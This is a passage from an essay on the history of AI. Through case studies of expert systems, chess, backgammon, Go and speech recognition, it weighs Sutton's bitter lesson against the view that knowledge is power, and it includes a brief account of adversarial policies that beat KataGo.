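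Feigenbaum and his colleagues' comparison of speeds is better evidence. They estimated that DENDRAL's specialised methods solved some problems up to 30,000 times faster than its most general ones, and Feigenbaum described the trade-off between generality and power as a kind of "law of nature". But they kept the general method. DENDRAL used its specialised rules to narrow a general search, and fell back on the general search when it had no rules for a family of molecules. They had also written a program that worked out new specialised rules from the general theory of mass spectrometry. They hoped to regain generality by automating how a system acquires knowledge, which is much closer to Sutton's view than one would expect from the slogan "knowledge is power".

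### MYCIN

MYCIN, the medical program described earlier, applied the idea to infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules. One said, roughly, that if a patient had a blood infection, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was evidence of strength 0.7 that they were *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, looking for rules that could settle it and asking the doctor for any missing facts. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, it combined them like this:

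combined strength = a + b × (1 − a)

Evidence of 0.7 and 0.4 combines to give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. This rule of thumb is not a proper theory of probability, but it worked well enough.

Victor Yu and colleagues published the main evaluation of MYCIN in 1979. For ten cases of meningitis, they collected recommended treatments from MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, two doctors in training and a medical student, along with the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged the treatments without knowing where they came from, which gave 80 judgements for each source. They found MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 65 percent of judgements. The Stanford specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent, and the student scored 30 percent. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, but they suggest that it was about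 as good. MYCIN never went into routine use, partly because a consultation took a doctor too long.

### Why the field drew the opposite lesson to Sutton's

Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a system performs a task well mainly because of what it knows about that task, which they called the Knowledge Principle. MYCIN's reasoning was simple and the chemists' rules were ordinary shortcuts, so the systems' power had to come from their knowledge. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful jobs, and that the same number again would take a system much of the way to expertise.

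Lenat and Feigenbaum also considered waiting for faster computers. They wrote that someone who wanted to make a blind search 43 million times faster might use 43 million processors by about 1995, or could have talked to the chemists in 1965. If computer speed doubles every eighteen months, as in Sutton's rule of thumb, a single computer would need about 38 years to become that much faster. In DENDRAL's figures for the same family of molecules, going from 18 to 20 carbon atoms makes the number of structures almost seven times larger. At that rate, the hundredfold gain that Sutton expects over ten years would allow for only about five more carbon atoms in the same search time. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that faster computers divide the search time by a constant, whereas knowledge can slow the growth of the search as problems get larger.

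This is a good argument against blind search, but it doesn't cover systems that use computation to learn, as AlphaFold did. They also made an exception for problems where the standard of success stays fixed, which they thought enough speed could solve. Their examples included beating every human at chess and understanding speech in real time, two of the four cases on which Sutton later based his historical claim.

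Expert systems then spread quickly, with thousands in fields from geology to finance. Lindsay and colleagues write that general methods failed when researchers turned from toy problems to useful ones, because these involved more specialised knowledge than the methods could handle or programmers could encode. They add that DENDRAL's success did not settle which approach was better, "but it attracted attention". A company that wanted a working system in two years also had no reason to wait for faster hardware.

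### The limits of expert systems, and Cyc

Expert systems were brittle, working well within their subject but failing absurdly outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a skin disease program that might diagnose a rusty car with measles. In another of their examples, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine. A person sees that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. A scheduling program that represents the machine only as available or unavailable can't infer this. Nor could engineers simply connect hundreds of expert systems to make a broader one, because each simplified things like time and belief in its own way.

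Chemists made only limited use of DENDRAL itself. By 1993 it no longer ran as a single package, although other programs included many of its parts.

Lenat concluded that the systems needed still more knowledge, the sort so obvious that nobody writes it down. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand. His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what the writer had assumed readers already knew. If a sentence said that a factory uses coke to turn ore into metal, they recorded that the metal must be worth more than the coke or the ore. Then they generalised this to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

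Lenat and Feigenbaum expected this to take about a decade, 200 person-years and $50 million. After that, they expected Cyc to learn faster by reading than it could from people typing knowledge in, and eventually to make discoveries of its own. They argued that the hand-written stage had to come first because a program with little knowledge learns slowly. Lenat's earlier learning programs, AM and Eurisko, had produced surprising results in mathematics and other subjects, then stopped producing new ones. He blamed how little knowledge they started with. He knew that Cyc was a gamble, and the profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that anyone with a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

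By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had taken around 2,000 person-years of work, ten times the estimate. It had paying customers, but it never learned to read well enough to replace manual entry. General logical inference was also too slow on so many statements, so the team wrote more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules.

Cyc's outcome is strong evidence against entering common sense by hand, but weaker evidence against the Knowledge Principle. Lenat and Feigenbaum used the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York" to show how much knowledge language requires. To understand that the speaker was the one flying, a reader has to know that people fly as passengers and statues don't fly. Today's language models handle such sentences easily, and they contain an enormous amount of knowledge, which they learned from text. Lenat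 and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of researchers who wanted an elegant solution. They were right that a system needs a great deal of knowledge, but wrong about how it would have to acquire it.

### Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence

Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked the search for "the Maxwell's Equations of Thought", after the four equations that describe electricity and magnetism. One reply is that people have already written such an equation. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as:

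Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a simulated world, and the sum Σ covers every environment that a computer program could produce. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so it measures how complex the environment is. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so simpler environments count for more.

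Suppose one environment needs a program of 3 bits and another needs 5. (Real programs would be much longer.) An agent that scores 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second gets 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1. An agent with these scores reversed gets only 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.025.

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. At each step, it considers every program that could be producing its environment and discards those that don't fit what it has seen. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. Then it chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average across these programs, assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards.

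Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Turing also proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish, so AIXI could not always find out whether a program fits the evidence. Hutter described a version limited to programs of length l and running time t, but the computation it needs at each step grows roughly as t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a much rougher approximation that learned noughts and crosses, a simple kind of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man from experience alone.

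AIXI shows that one short principle can produce intelligent behaviour in any computable world, if computation is unlimited. The Knowledge Principle must therefore be a claim about agents with limited computation. But even AIXI needs some built-in structure, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can stop AIXI from ever exploring, by making it too sure that exploring will be disastrous.

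### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a definition that takes the limits of computers into account. In work with Devika Subramanian in the 1990s, he called an agent bounded optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment:

best program = the p with the highest V(p, M, E), out of all programs that machine M can run

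E is the kind of environment the agent will face, and V is how well the agent does there, including a penalty for the time it spends thinking. In chess with a clock, a program that would find the perfect move after an hour may lose to one that finds a decent move in a minute. Unlike AIXI, a bounded optimal program always exists for a real computer, because only a finite number of possible programs are small enough to fit in its memory.

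A builder can use these definitions to decide what to measure, and to avoid aiming for perfect decisions on a machine that can't make them in time. But neither provides a practical way to find the best program, since even one kilobyte of memory can hold 2^8192 different programs, far too many to test. Russell's definition also doesn't favour either strategy, because the best program might be a short learning rule or a long list of facts, depending on the machine. In these terms, Sutton's historical claim is that the best program changes as computers improve. A system like DENDRAL may have been close to the best program for a 1965 computer, even if it would be the wrong choice today.

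### Principles that might explain why learning works

Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr on a theory of stereo vision in the 1970s, still thinks that intelligence has basic principles. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (2026), he and Gabrieli accept that engineers have built AI without knowing these principles. They compare the field to the study of electricity between 1800, when Volta invented the battery, and 1864, when Maxwell produced his theory of electromagnetism. They propose two principles that might explain why neural networks can learn so much.

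One is sparse compositionality, which means that the functions worth learning are built from small parts with few inputs each. For a function with eight inputs that can each have ten values, a table of every combination would have 100 million entries. But if the function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it can be built from seven small functions. If the intermediate results also have ten possible values, each small function needs a table of 100 entries, for a total of 700. Poggio and Gabrieli argue that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently must have a structure of this kind, and that deep networks learn well because their layers can match it.

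The other principle, genericity, concerns whether a learner can find the structure. A function that checks whether 20 inputs contain an odd number of 1s is easy to build from small parts, but no single input gives any hint of the answer, so a network that learns by small adjustments gets almost no information about which adjustments to make. Poggio and Gabrieli conjecture that real-world functions usually contain simple patterns that guide a learner toward the structure.

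They say that some of the mathematics is already proved and that genericity is more of a conjecture. Even if both principles are true, they describe the kind of world in which a general learner can succeed but don't specify what it would know. The principles are therefore compatible with most of what Minsky and Marr believed. Someone building a learner would also want to know which small parts a particular task has, and the first principle only guarantees that they exist.

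### Specialisation without expert knowledge

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject generality as a goal. They argue that people only seem general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, plays chess brilliantly for a human, but a modern computer can easily beat him. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no agent with finite resources could be good at every computable task, and they cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support. They would rather measure how quickly a system learns new and useful tasks.

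Hassabis had objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a brain can be general if it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these. But their objection to Legg and Hutter is weaker than it looks, because Υ is a score, and one agent can score higher than another without being good at everything.

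Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the best available specialists and combining them where necessary, since an AI that predicts how proteins fold should not also have to do housework. This revives the "big switch" idea that Feigenbaum and colleagues discussed in 1971, in which a general system is a collection of experts and a way to choose between them. Language models are an obvious counterexample, because a single model can write code, translate and solve olympiad problems. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send each input to specialised parts of the network. But if such models count as specialised, it is hard to see what evidence could favour generality.

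Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless accept the bitter lesson. They distinguish between focusing a system on one subject and building its designers' knowledge of that subject into it. They expect that as computing power grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but that it will still help if the system works on nothing else. DENDRAL focused on one subject and also relied on chemists' rules, and on their view only the reliance on rules has become outdated.

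## What happened in chess, backgammon and Go

Lenat and Feigenbaum exempted chess from their Knowledge Principle because they expected a fast enough computer to beat every human without much knowledge. Sutton thinks this happened in 1997, and that Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In his account, researchers first used human understanding of each game so that their programs could search less, and these efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once somebody made search work on a large scale. Games are a good test of his account because programs have played people and each other since the 1950s, and most of the scores survive.

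### Chess programs that examined fewer moves

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 1.8 billion lines of play. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two approaches. A Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth, and a Type B program examines only the promising ones. Shannon preferred Type B, which is closer to how strong players think. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program at IBM picked the seven most plausible moves in each position and looked four moves ahead. It compared 7⁴ = 2,401 positions and took about eight minutes per move.

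Chess, a program by Larry Atkin, David Slate and Keith Gorlen of Northwestern University, was also Type B at first. It won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, but Slate and Atkin grew dissatisfied with it. In passages quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they called its organisation a mess and said that even the formula for scoring positions was hard to find in the program listing. They rewrote the program in 1973 and "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which they admitted looked like a more primitive method.

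Mistakes in selective search add up. If a program includes the right move in its shortlist 95 percent of the time, it will follow a line of six key moves to the end only about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶). A full search never leaves out a move, and it takes less computation than it seems to. If the program tries the best moves first, alpha-beta reduces the 1.8 billion lines in the example above to about 86,000.

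The new version won its first tournament within months, and its successors won the world computer championship in 1977. This fits Sutton's account, and the state of the old code supports his claim that hand-built knowledge complicates a system. But the selective version had won every year too, so the tournaments don't show that full-width search was already better in 1973. The main advantage of full-width search was its improvement with every faster computer. The 1978 version still lost a match to David Levy, an international master who had bet ten years earlier that no program would beat him by then.

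### Botvinnik's Pioneer

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, tried to copy a master's thinking more closely than anyone else. From about 1970 he and his team worked on Pioneer, a program that represented a position as groups of pieces with the paths they could take towards a target. It was meant to search very few lines, but deeply. Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), who worked on the program, reported that it chose moves and followed lines as a highly rated player would, but was too slow for tournament play.

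Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, wrote the harshest review, which Hudson (1994) posted online as *Berliner paper about Botvinnik*. Berliner complained that after more than twenty years Botvinnik's team had not published a single complete game. Botvinnik had set sixty problems for his future program, and his 1984 book showed it solving one of them, a famous endgame study. Berliner said that any good program of the time could have solved this study in seconds by searching nine moves deep. He also thought the published analyses had been touched up. In one, the program stopped at a position it rated as safe for White, although Black could win a rook on the next move.

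Berliner had a personal stake, since he feared that Botvinnik's reputation would influence research funders. But he did not oppose human-style chess programs. He had written his doctoral thesis on them and was still building one. His technical objection was that planning cannot replace search, because no plan anticipates everything that can go wrong. Chess has thousands of positions that are hard to judge without search. He estimated that one of Botvinnik's would take twenty pages of code to judge correctly that way, whereas looking at twenty more positions would probably settle it.

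The Chessprogramming wiki says Botvinnik's team never completed Pioneer, so its failure is only weak evidence about what a finished program of this kind could do. Berliner's thesis program, CAPS, is a better test because it did play. He guessed it was weaker than an ordinary club player, and abandoned it.

### What Deep Blue contained

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It had 480 special chess chips and could examine about 200 million positions per second, some 40 million times as many as Bernstein's program. Sutton is right that its success was based on this search, and he acknowledges that learning played little part.

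But Deep Blue also contained a lot of human knowledge about chess. Its formula for scoring positions had about 8,000 features, such as pawns that block each other and rooks on open lines, and its designers set most of the weights by hand. They wanted to include every consideration they could find in chess books and add others to address known weaknesses of computers. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. A second, automatic book summarised 700,000 grandmaster games and nudged the search towards moves that had worked for strong players. The machine could also look up the correct result of any endgame with five or fewer pieces.

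Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. IBM's team then roughly doubled its speed and added features, and a grandmaster played against it to find its weaknesses. Because these changes were made together, the 1997 result cannot show how much each one contributed. It does show that human knowledge and massive search can work well together. The knowledge that had caused trouble in the early 1970s was about which moves to ignore. Deep Blue's features only scored positions, so a bad feature could make a score less accurate without stopping the search from considering a move.

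### Samuel's checkers program

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel distinguished two ways to build a learning machine. One was a randomly connected network that learned from reward and punishment, an approach that should eventually lead to a general-purpose learner. The other was a highly organised system designed to learn only certain things. He chose the second because he could make it work on the computers he had.

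Samuel's program learned in two ways. First, it stored the scores of positions it had already examined. Suppose it looks three moves ahead to score a position and stores the result. If it meets that position again at the end of another three-move search, the stored score already accounts for three further moves, so the program is effectively looking six moves ahead. It also adjusted the weights in its scoring formula, partly by playing against itself. Samuel reported that it could learn to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of machine time.

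Arthur Samuel refused to give his checkers program standard openings, but he did supply the terms of its scoring formula. He had tried several abstract ways to score a position without the usual concepts of checkers, and none worked. He also fixed the sign of the most important term, which counts pieces. With the sign reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces as efficiently as possible.

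*Machine Learning Explained*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, says that the formula drew on more than thirty measures of a position and that by 1961 the program had beaten the Connecticut champion. The encyclopedia entry *Samuel's Checkers Player* describes a one-game win over one of America's best players. Both accounts probably refer to Robert Nealey, who was much weaker than the leading masters. In 1966 two contenders for the world title played four games each against the program and won all eight. Later champion programs relied more on search. Chinook, a program with a hand-tuned scoring formula and huge endgame tables, became world champion in 1994, and in 2007 its developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

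### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM came much closer to the general learner that Samuel had put aside. He chose backgammon, where the dice make deep search impractical, so a program needs good judgement. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so every move ahead multiplies the possibilities by about 400. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro explained how a neural network could learn that judgement by playing against itself, using temporal-difference learning.

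The first version of TD-Gammon received only the number of pieces at each point on the board. It started by playing at random, and its early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it learned to hit exposed pieces and play safely, and after tens of thousands it picked up subtler ideas. After 200,000 games it was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features such as the strength of a blockade. Tesauro found that a network that taught itself did better than networks trained on a very large set of expert examples with the same inputs.

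He then gave the self-taught network Neurogammon's hand-made features, and it became much stronger than any earlier program. These are its results against some of the world's best players:

| Version | Games | Points lost overall | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

The later versions had practised more and searched a little way ahead. All of them had the hand-made features, so the program that reached world class combined general learning with expert knowledge. Still, no expert taught it which moves to play, and it changed how experts play. For some opening rolls, most tournament players used to leave a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point. TD-Gammon moved one of its back pieces instead, and experts came to favour that move.

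Researchers expected the method to work as well elsewhere, but Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver noted that several attempts in Othello, Go and chess had been disappointing. Backgammon was easier, they wrote, partly because games are quick to simulate, a small change in the position usually makes a small difference to its value, and the dice force a program into positions it would not have chosen. Their own chess program, KnightCap, combined the method with search and learned by playing people on the internet. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in 308 games, which made it a strong amateur. But for about twenty years after TD-Gammon, no program reached the top in chess or Go by learning from self-play.

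### Monte Carlo search in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround more territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and it is hard to tell who is winning by counting stones. Programmers therefore wrote rules and patterns based on what Go players know. Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of this kind, lost to the strong amateur Martin Müller in 1998 even though he let it place 29 extra stones before the game.

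The first big advance was a new kind of search. Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. It scores a position by playing games from it to the end, more or less at random, and counting the wins. One cycle has four steps:

1. Starting from the present position, the program moves down the tree of positions it has already examined, choosing the most promising move each time.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
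3. It plays a quick game from there to the end.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move it chose on the way down.

A common rule for the first step gives each move this score:

score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

The program has tried the move n times and won w of those games. N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c controls how strongly it favors moves it has tried less often. Suppose it has tried move A 60 times with 36 wins, and move B 10 times with 5 wins. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87 and B scores 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15. The program tries B next, because 10 games are too few to rule it out. After thousands of cycles, it plays the move it has tried most often.

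Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how much sampling moves, and deliberately missing some, upset researchers who had grown up with the chess approach, where a program must never miss a move. By 2013 these programs could beat professionals when given a head start of four stones. This is progress through search, as Sutton says, but faster computers running the old kind of search would not have produced it. The best programs also used patterns, some written by hand and some learned from human games, to make their quick games more realistic.

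### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. Its developers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. They improved a copy of this network by having it play against itself, then used the copy's games to train a second network that estimated the chance of winning. During a game, the first network suggested moves to try, and the second helped score the positions the search reached.

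AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Plaat writes that experts had not expected this for at least another ten years. AlphaGo's developers compared two versions of the network that suggested moves, one that imitated human players and a copy that had improved by self-play. The imitating version worked better in the search, although the copy was the stronger player on its own. The developers thought this might be because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

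AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used no human games at all. A single network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. The search uses both to examine 1,600 continuations, and the share of visits that each move receives gives an improved set of probabilities, π. After the game, the developers' training program adjusts the network to reduce this error:

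error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first part of the error teaches the network to predict who will win, and the second to suggest the moves that the search ended up preferring. A better network makes the search better, and the search then provides better targets for the network.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it won a match against that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days. DeepMind compared the versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points means an expected score of:

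1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Version | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| The one that beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| The one that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master implies an expected score of about 87 percent, and it won their match 89–11. Master used much the same network design and learning method, but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. The table therefore suggests that better general methods produced most of the improvement since the Lee Sedol match, 1,119 of 1,446 points, before DeepMind removed the human knowledge. Removing it coincided with the remaining 327-point gain. DeepMind also trained an identical network only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the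 stronger player within 24 hours of training.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then the leading program, after four hours of training. But DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, so one chip would have needed more than two years. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero relied more on learning and, like human players, needed far less search during the game, though nobody had programmed it with the way humans do this.

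AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules, a representation of the board as a grid, a network suited to grids and the tree search. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change a position's value, so it could train on each game in eight orientations. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, because chess lacks them. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero without using the rules in its search. It relied on a model it had learned of what moves lead to, though its designers still supplied the legal moves in the actual position and the result of the game.

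### What KataGo and Stockfish kept

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019, learns from self-play but also uses some human knowledge of the game. Its network receives information such as which stones the opponent could capture in a ladder, a forced chase that can run across the whole board. During training, the network predicts the final score and who will own each point, as well as who will win, which gives it several hundred pieces of feedback per game instead of one.

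Wu measured how much more computation KataGo needed without each improvement. The Go-specific inputs made learning about 1.55 times as efficient and the extra predictions about 1.65 times, or 2.6 times together. Four improvements that would also work in other games made it about 3.6 times as efficient. In 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero that Facebook had trained for two weeks on about 2,000. The 2.6-fold gain in efficiency is valuable to anyone without DeepMind's budget. Sutton could reply that, by his rule of thumb, computing power grows that much in about two years. KataGo is still one of the strongest Go programs, and volunteers continue to train it.

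Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that people had written and tuned over many years. Its developers then added a small neural network, an idea from computer shogi. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again. This lets it still examine millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor. The network learned from scores that Stockfish's own search had produced, and later from games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The network made Stockfish much stronger, and in 2024 the developers removed the hand-written formula.

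Stockfish's developers kept the search, which descends from the one in the 1970s programs but has many rules for abandoning unpromising lines early. These rules make the search selective again, though most of them depend on how the search is progressing rather than on chess plans. People invent the rules, and the project keeps one only if it helps in thousands of test games on volunteers' computers. Stockfish has won most of the main computer championships since 2020, usually ahead of Leela. The two use different hardware, so the comparison isn't exact, but the purest general method does not lead in chess today. The top program no longer contains hand-written knowledge of what makes a position good, which is the part Sutton would have expected to disappear.

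### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though human amateurs could beat it. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, and then surround the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. A competent human player would see the danger by counting the ring's liberties, the empty points next to it, because a group with none left is captured. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

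The same trick worked to some extent on other top Go programs. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, and in 2024 some of the same researchers tested this defence and two others: training a program repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the usual network with a transformer, the design behind language models. Newly trained attackers still beat the three defended programs in 91, 81 and 78 percent of games, mostly with variations on the ring.

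AlphaGo Zero's developers described it as learning without human knowledge, and these results show that such learning can miss something a human player finds simple. Self-play teaches a program about the positions that it and its copies tend to reach, and good players rarely build such rings. People had studied Go programs for decades, but another learning program found the weakness. Nobody has shown that adding the missing rule by hand would protect a program from the next attack.

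### What the games show

Sutton's account is right about the direction of change. Hand-written rules for choosing moves failed first, in chess in the 1970s and in Go after 2006. Hand-written scoring formulas lasted much longer, but learned ones have replaced them in the best programs for both games. He is less accurate in treating human knowledge as irrelevant or harmful along the way. Deep Blue, TD-Gammon and AlphaGo were the first programs to reach world class in their games, and all three depended on human knowledge. Go had a program that learned without human examples within two years of AlphaGo, but chess did not have one until twenty years after Deep Blue.

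All these games also suited general methods unusually well. Samuel explained in 1959 that he wanted an activity with definite, known rules, a clear goal and a measure of progress towards it, and he admitted that many economically important problems have no such rules. Known rules let a computer simulate the game perfectly, and the result of each game provides a reward without anyone having to judge the play. Because simulation is so fast, AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours, and its mistakes wasted only computation.

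## What happened in speech, translation and vision

Programs for speech, translation and vision have to learn from recordings, translated texts and photographs. They can't generate their own practice material as AlphaZero did, because nobody can write down the rules of these tasks well enough for a computer to simulate them. Sutton nevertheless sees the same pattern as in the games.

### The DARPA speech programme

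Sutton describes a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA. By his account, methods that used knowledge of words, the vocal tract and phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) lost to statistical methods that used hidden Markov models.

DARPA funded several groups to work on speech understanding from 1971 to 1976. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list the targets in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. A system should handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room with a good microphone. The grammar could be highly artificial and the task narrow. The system should misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences and take at most a few times as long as the speaker, on a computer that ran 100 million instructions per second.

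Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, divided the work among independent modules for syllables, words, phrases and so on. Each module read the others' guesses from a shared "blackboard" and added its own, and a scheduler chose the most promising guess to pursue next. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, had similar modules but a more fixed way of controlling them. Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, combined most of its knowledge before it heard anyone speak:

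1. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, in which each route from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a smaller network of the ways people pronounce it.
3. It applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet.

The network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. To recognise a sentence, Harpy moved through it one segment of sound at a time. It kept every route that scored close to the best one and dropped the rest, a technique called beam search. It typically checked only about 3 percent of the nodes.

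These were the results in 1976, including those of a fourth system from the System Development Corporation (SDC):

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | not set | many | under 10% | about 300 |
| Harpy | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
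| SDC | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the targets. HWIM had a harder task because its grammar allowed an average of 196 words at each point in a sentence, compared with 33 for Harpy. But Harpy was faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II on the same test.

Harpy, the winner in 1976, contained a lot of linguistic knowledge and was not a hidden Markov model. The programme had also produced a hidden Markov model, Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for the earlier Hearsay-I, but was five to ten times slower. Harpy's designers took the idea of a single network from Dragon, left out the probabilities of moving from one node to the next, and added the faster search. In *The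 Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, calls Dragon "clearly the best" of the systems. But he wrote this memoir more than thirty years later, and Harpy has the better recorded scores.

Sutton could still claim Harpy as a success for search. Erman and colleagues thought it beat Hearsay-II mainly because it could search more possibilities, had better rules for the sounds between words, and had been tested more. They worried that Harpy's network would become too large for a more complicated language, but noted that memory and processing kept getting cheaper. Reddy called speech one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system faster as well as more accurate.

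### Hidden Markov models and IBM

IBM sent people to the DARPA meetings but did not compete. Jelinek recalls that the company started speech research because it feared computers would become powerful enough for every customer's needs, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would need a lot of computing power. When the group started in 1972, few of its members knew anything about speech.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of states that the computer can't observe directly, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. Suppose a model of the word "no" has two states, N and O. A program labels each hundredth of a second of sound as either n or o. The model begins in N. After each label it stays in N with probability 0.6 or moves to O with probability 0.4, and once it reaches O it stays there until the word ends. State N produces the label n 80 percent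 of the time, and O produces the label o 90 percent of the time. If the labels are n, n, o, there are two ways the model could have produced them and finished in O:

- N, N, O: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.138
- N, O, O: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.029

The word "no" therefore produces these labels with probability 0.167. The program makes the same calculation for other words and compares the results. The model can stay in a state for any number of steps, so it handles both fast and slow speech.

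A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the probabilities. It starts with rough values, estimates which states produced each part of the recordings, adjusts the values to fit, and repeats. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors consider this algorithm the biggest single advance in the history of speech recognition (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, 2012).

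IBM combined this model of sounds with a model of which words people are likely to say:

best sentence = the W with the highest P(A | W) × P(W)

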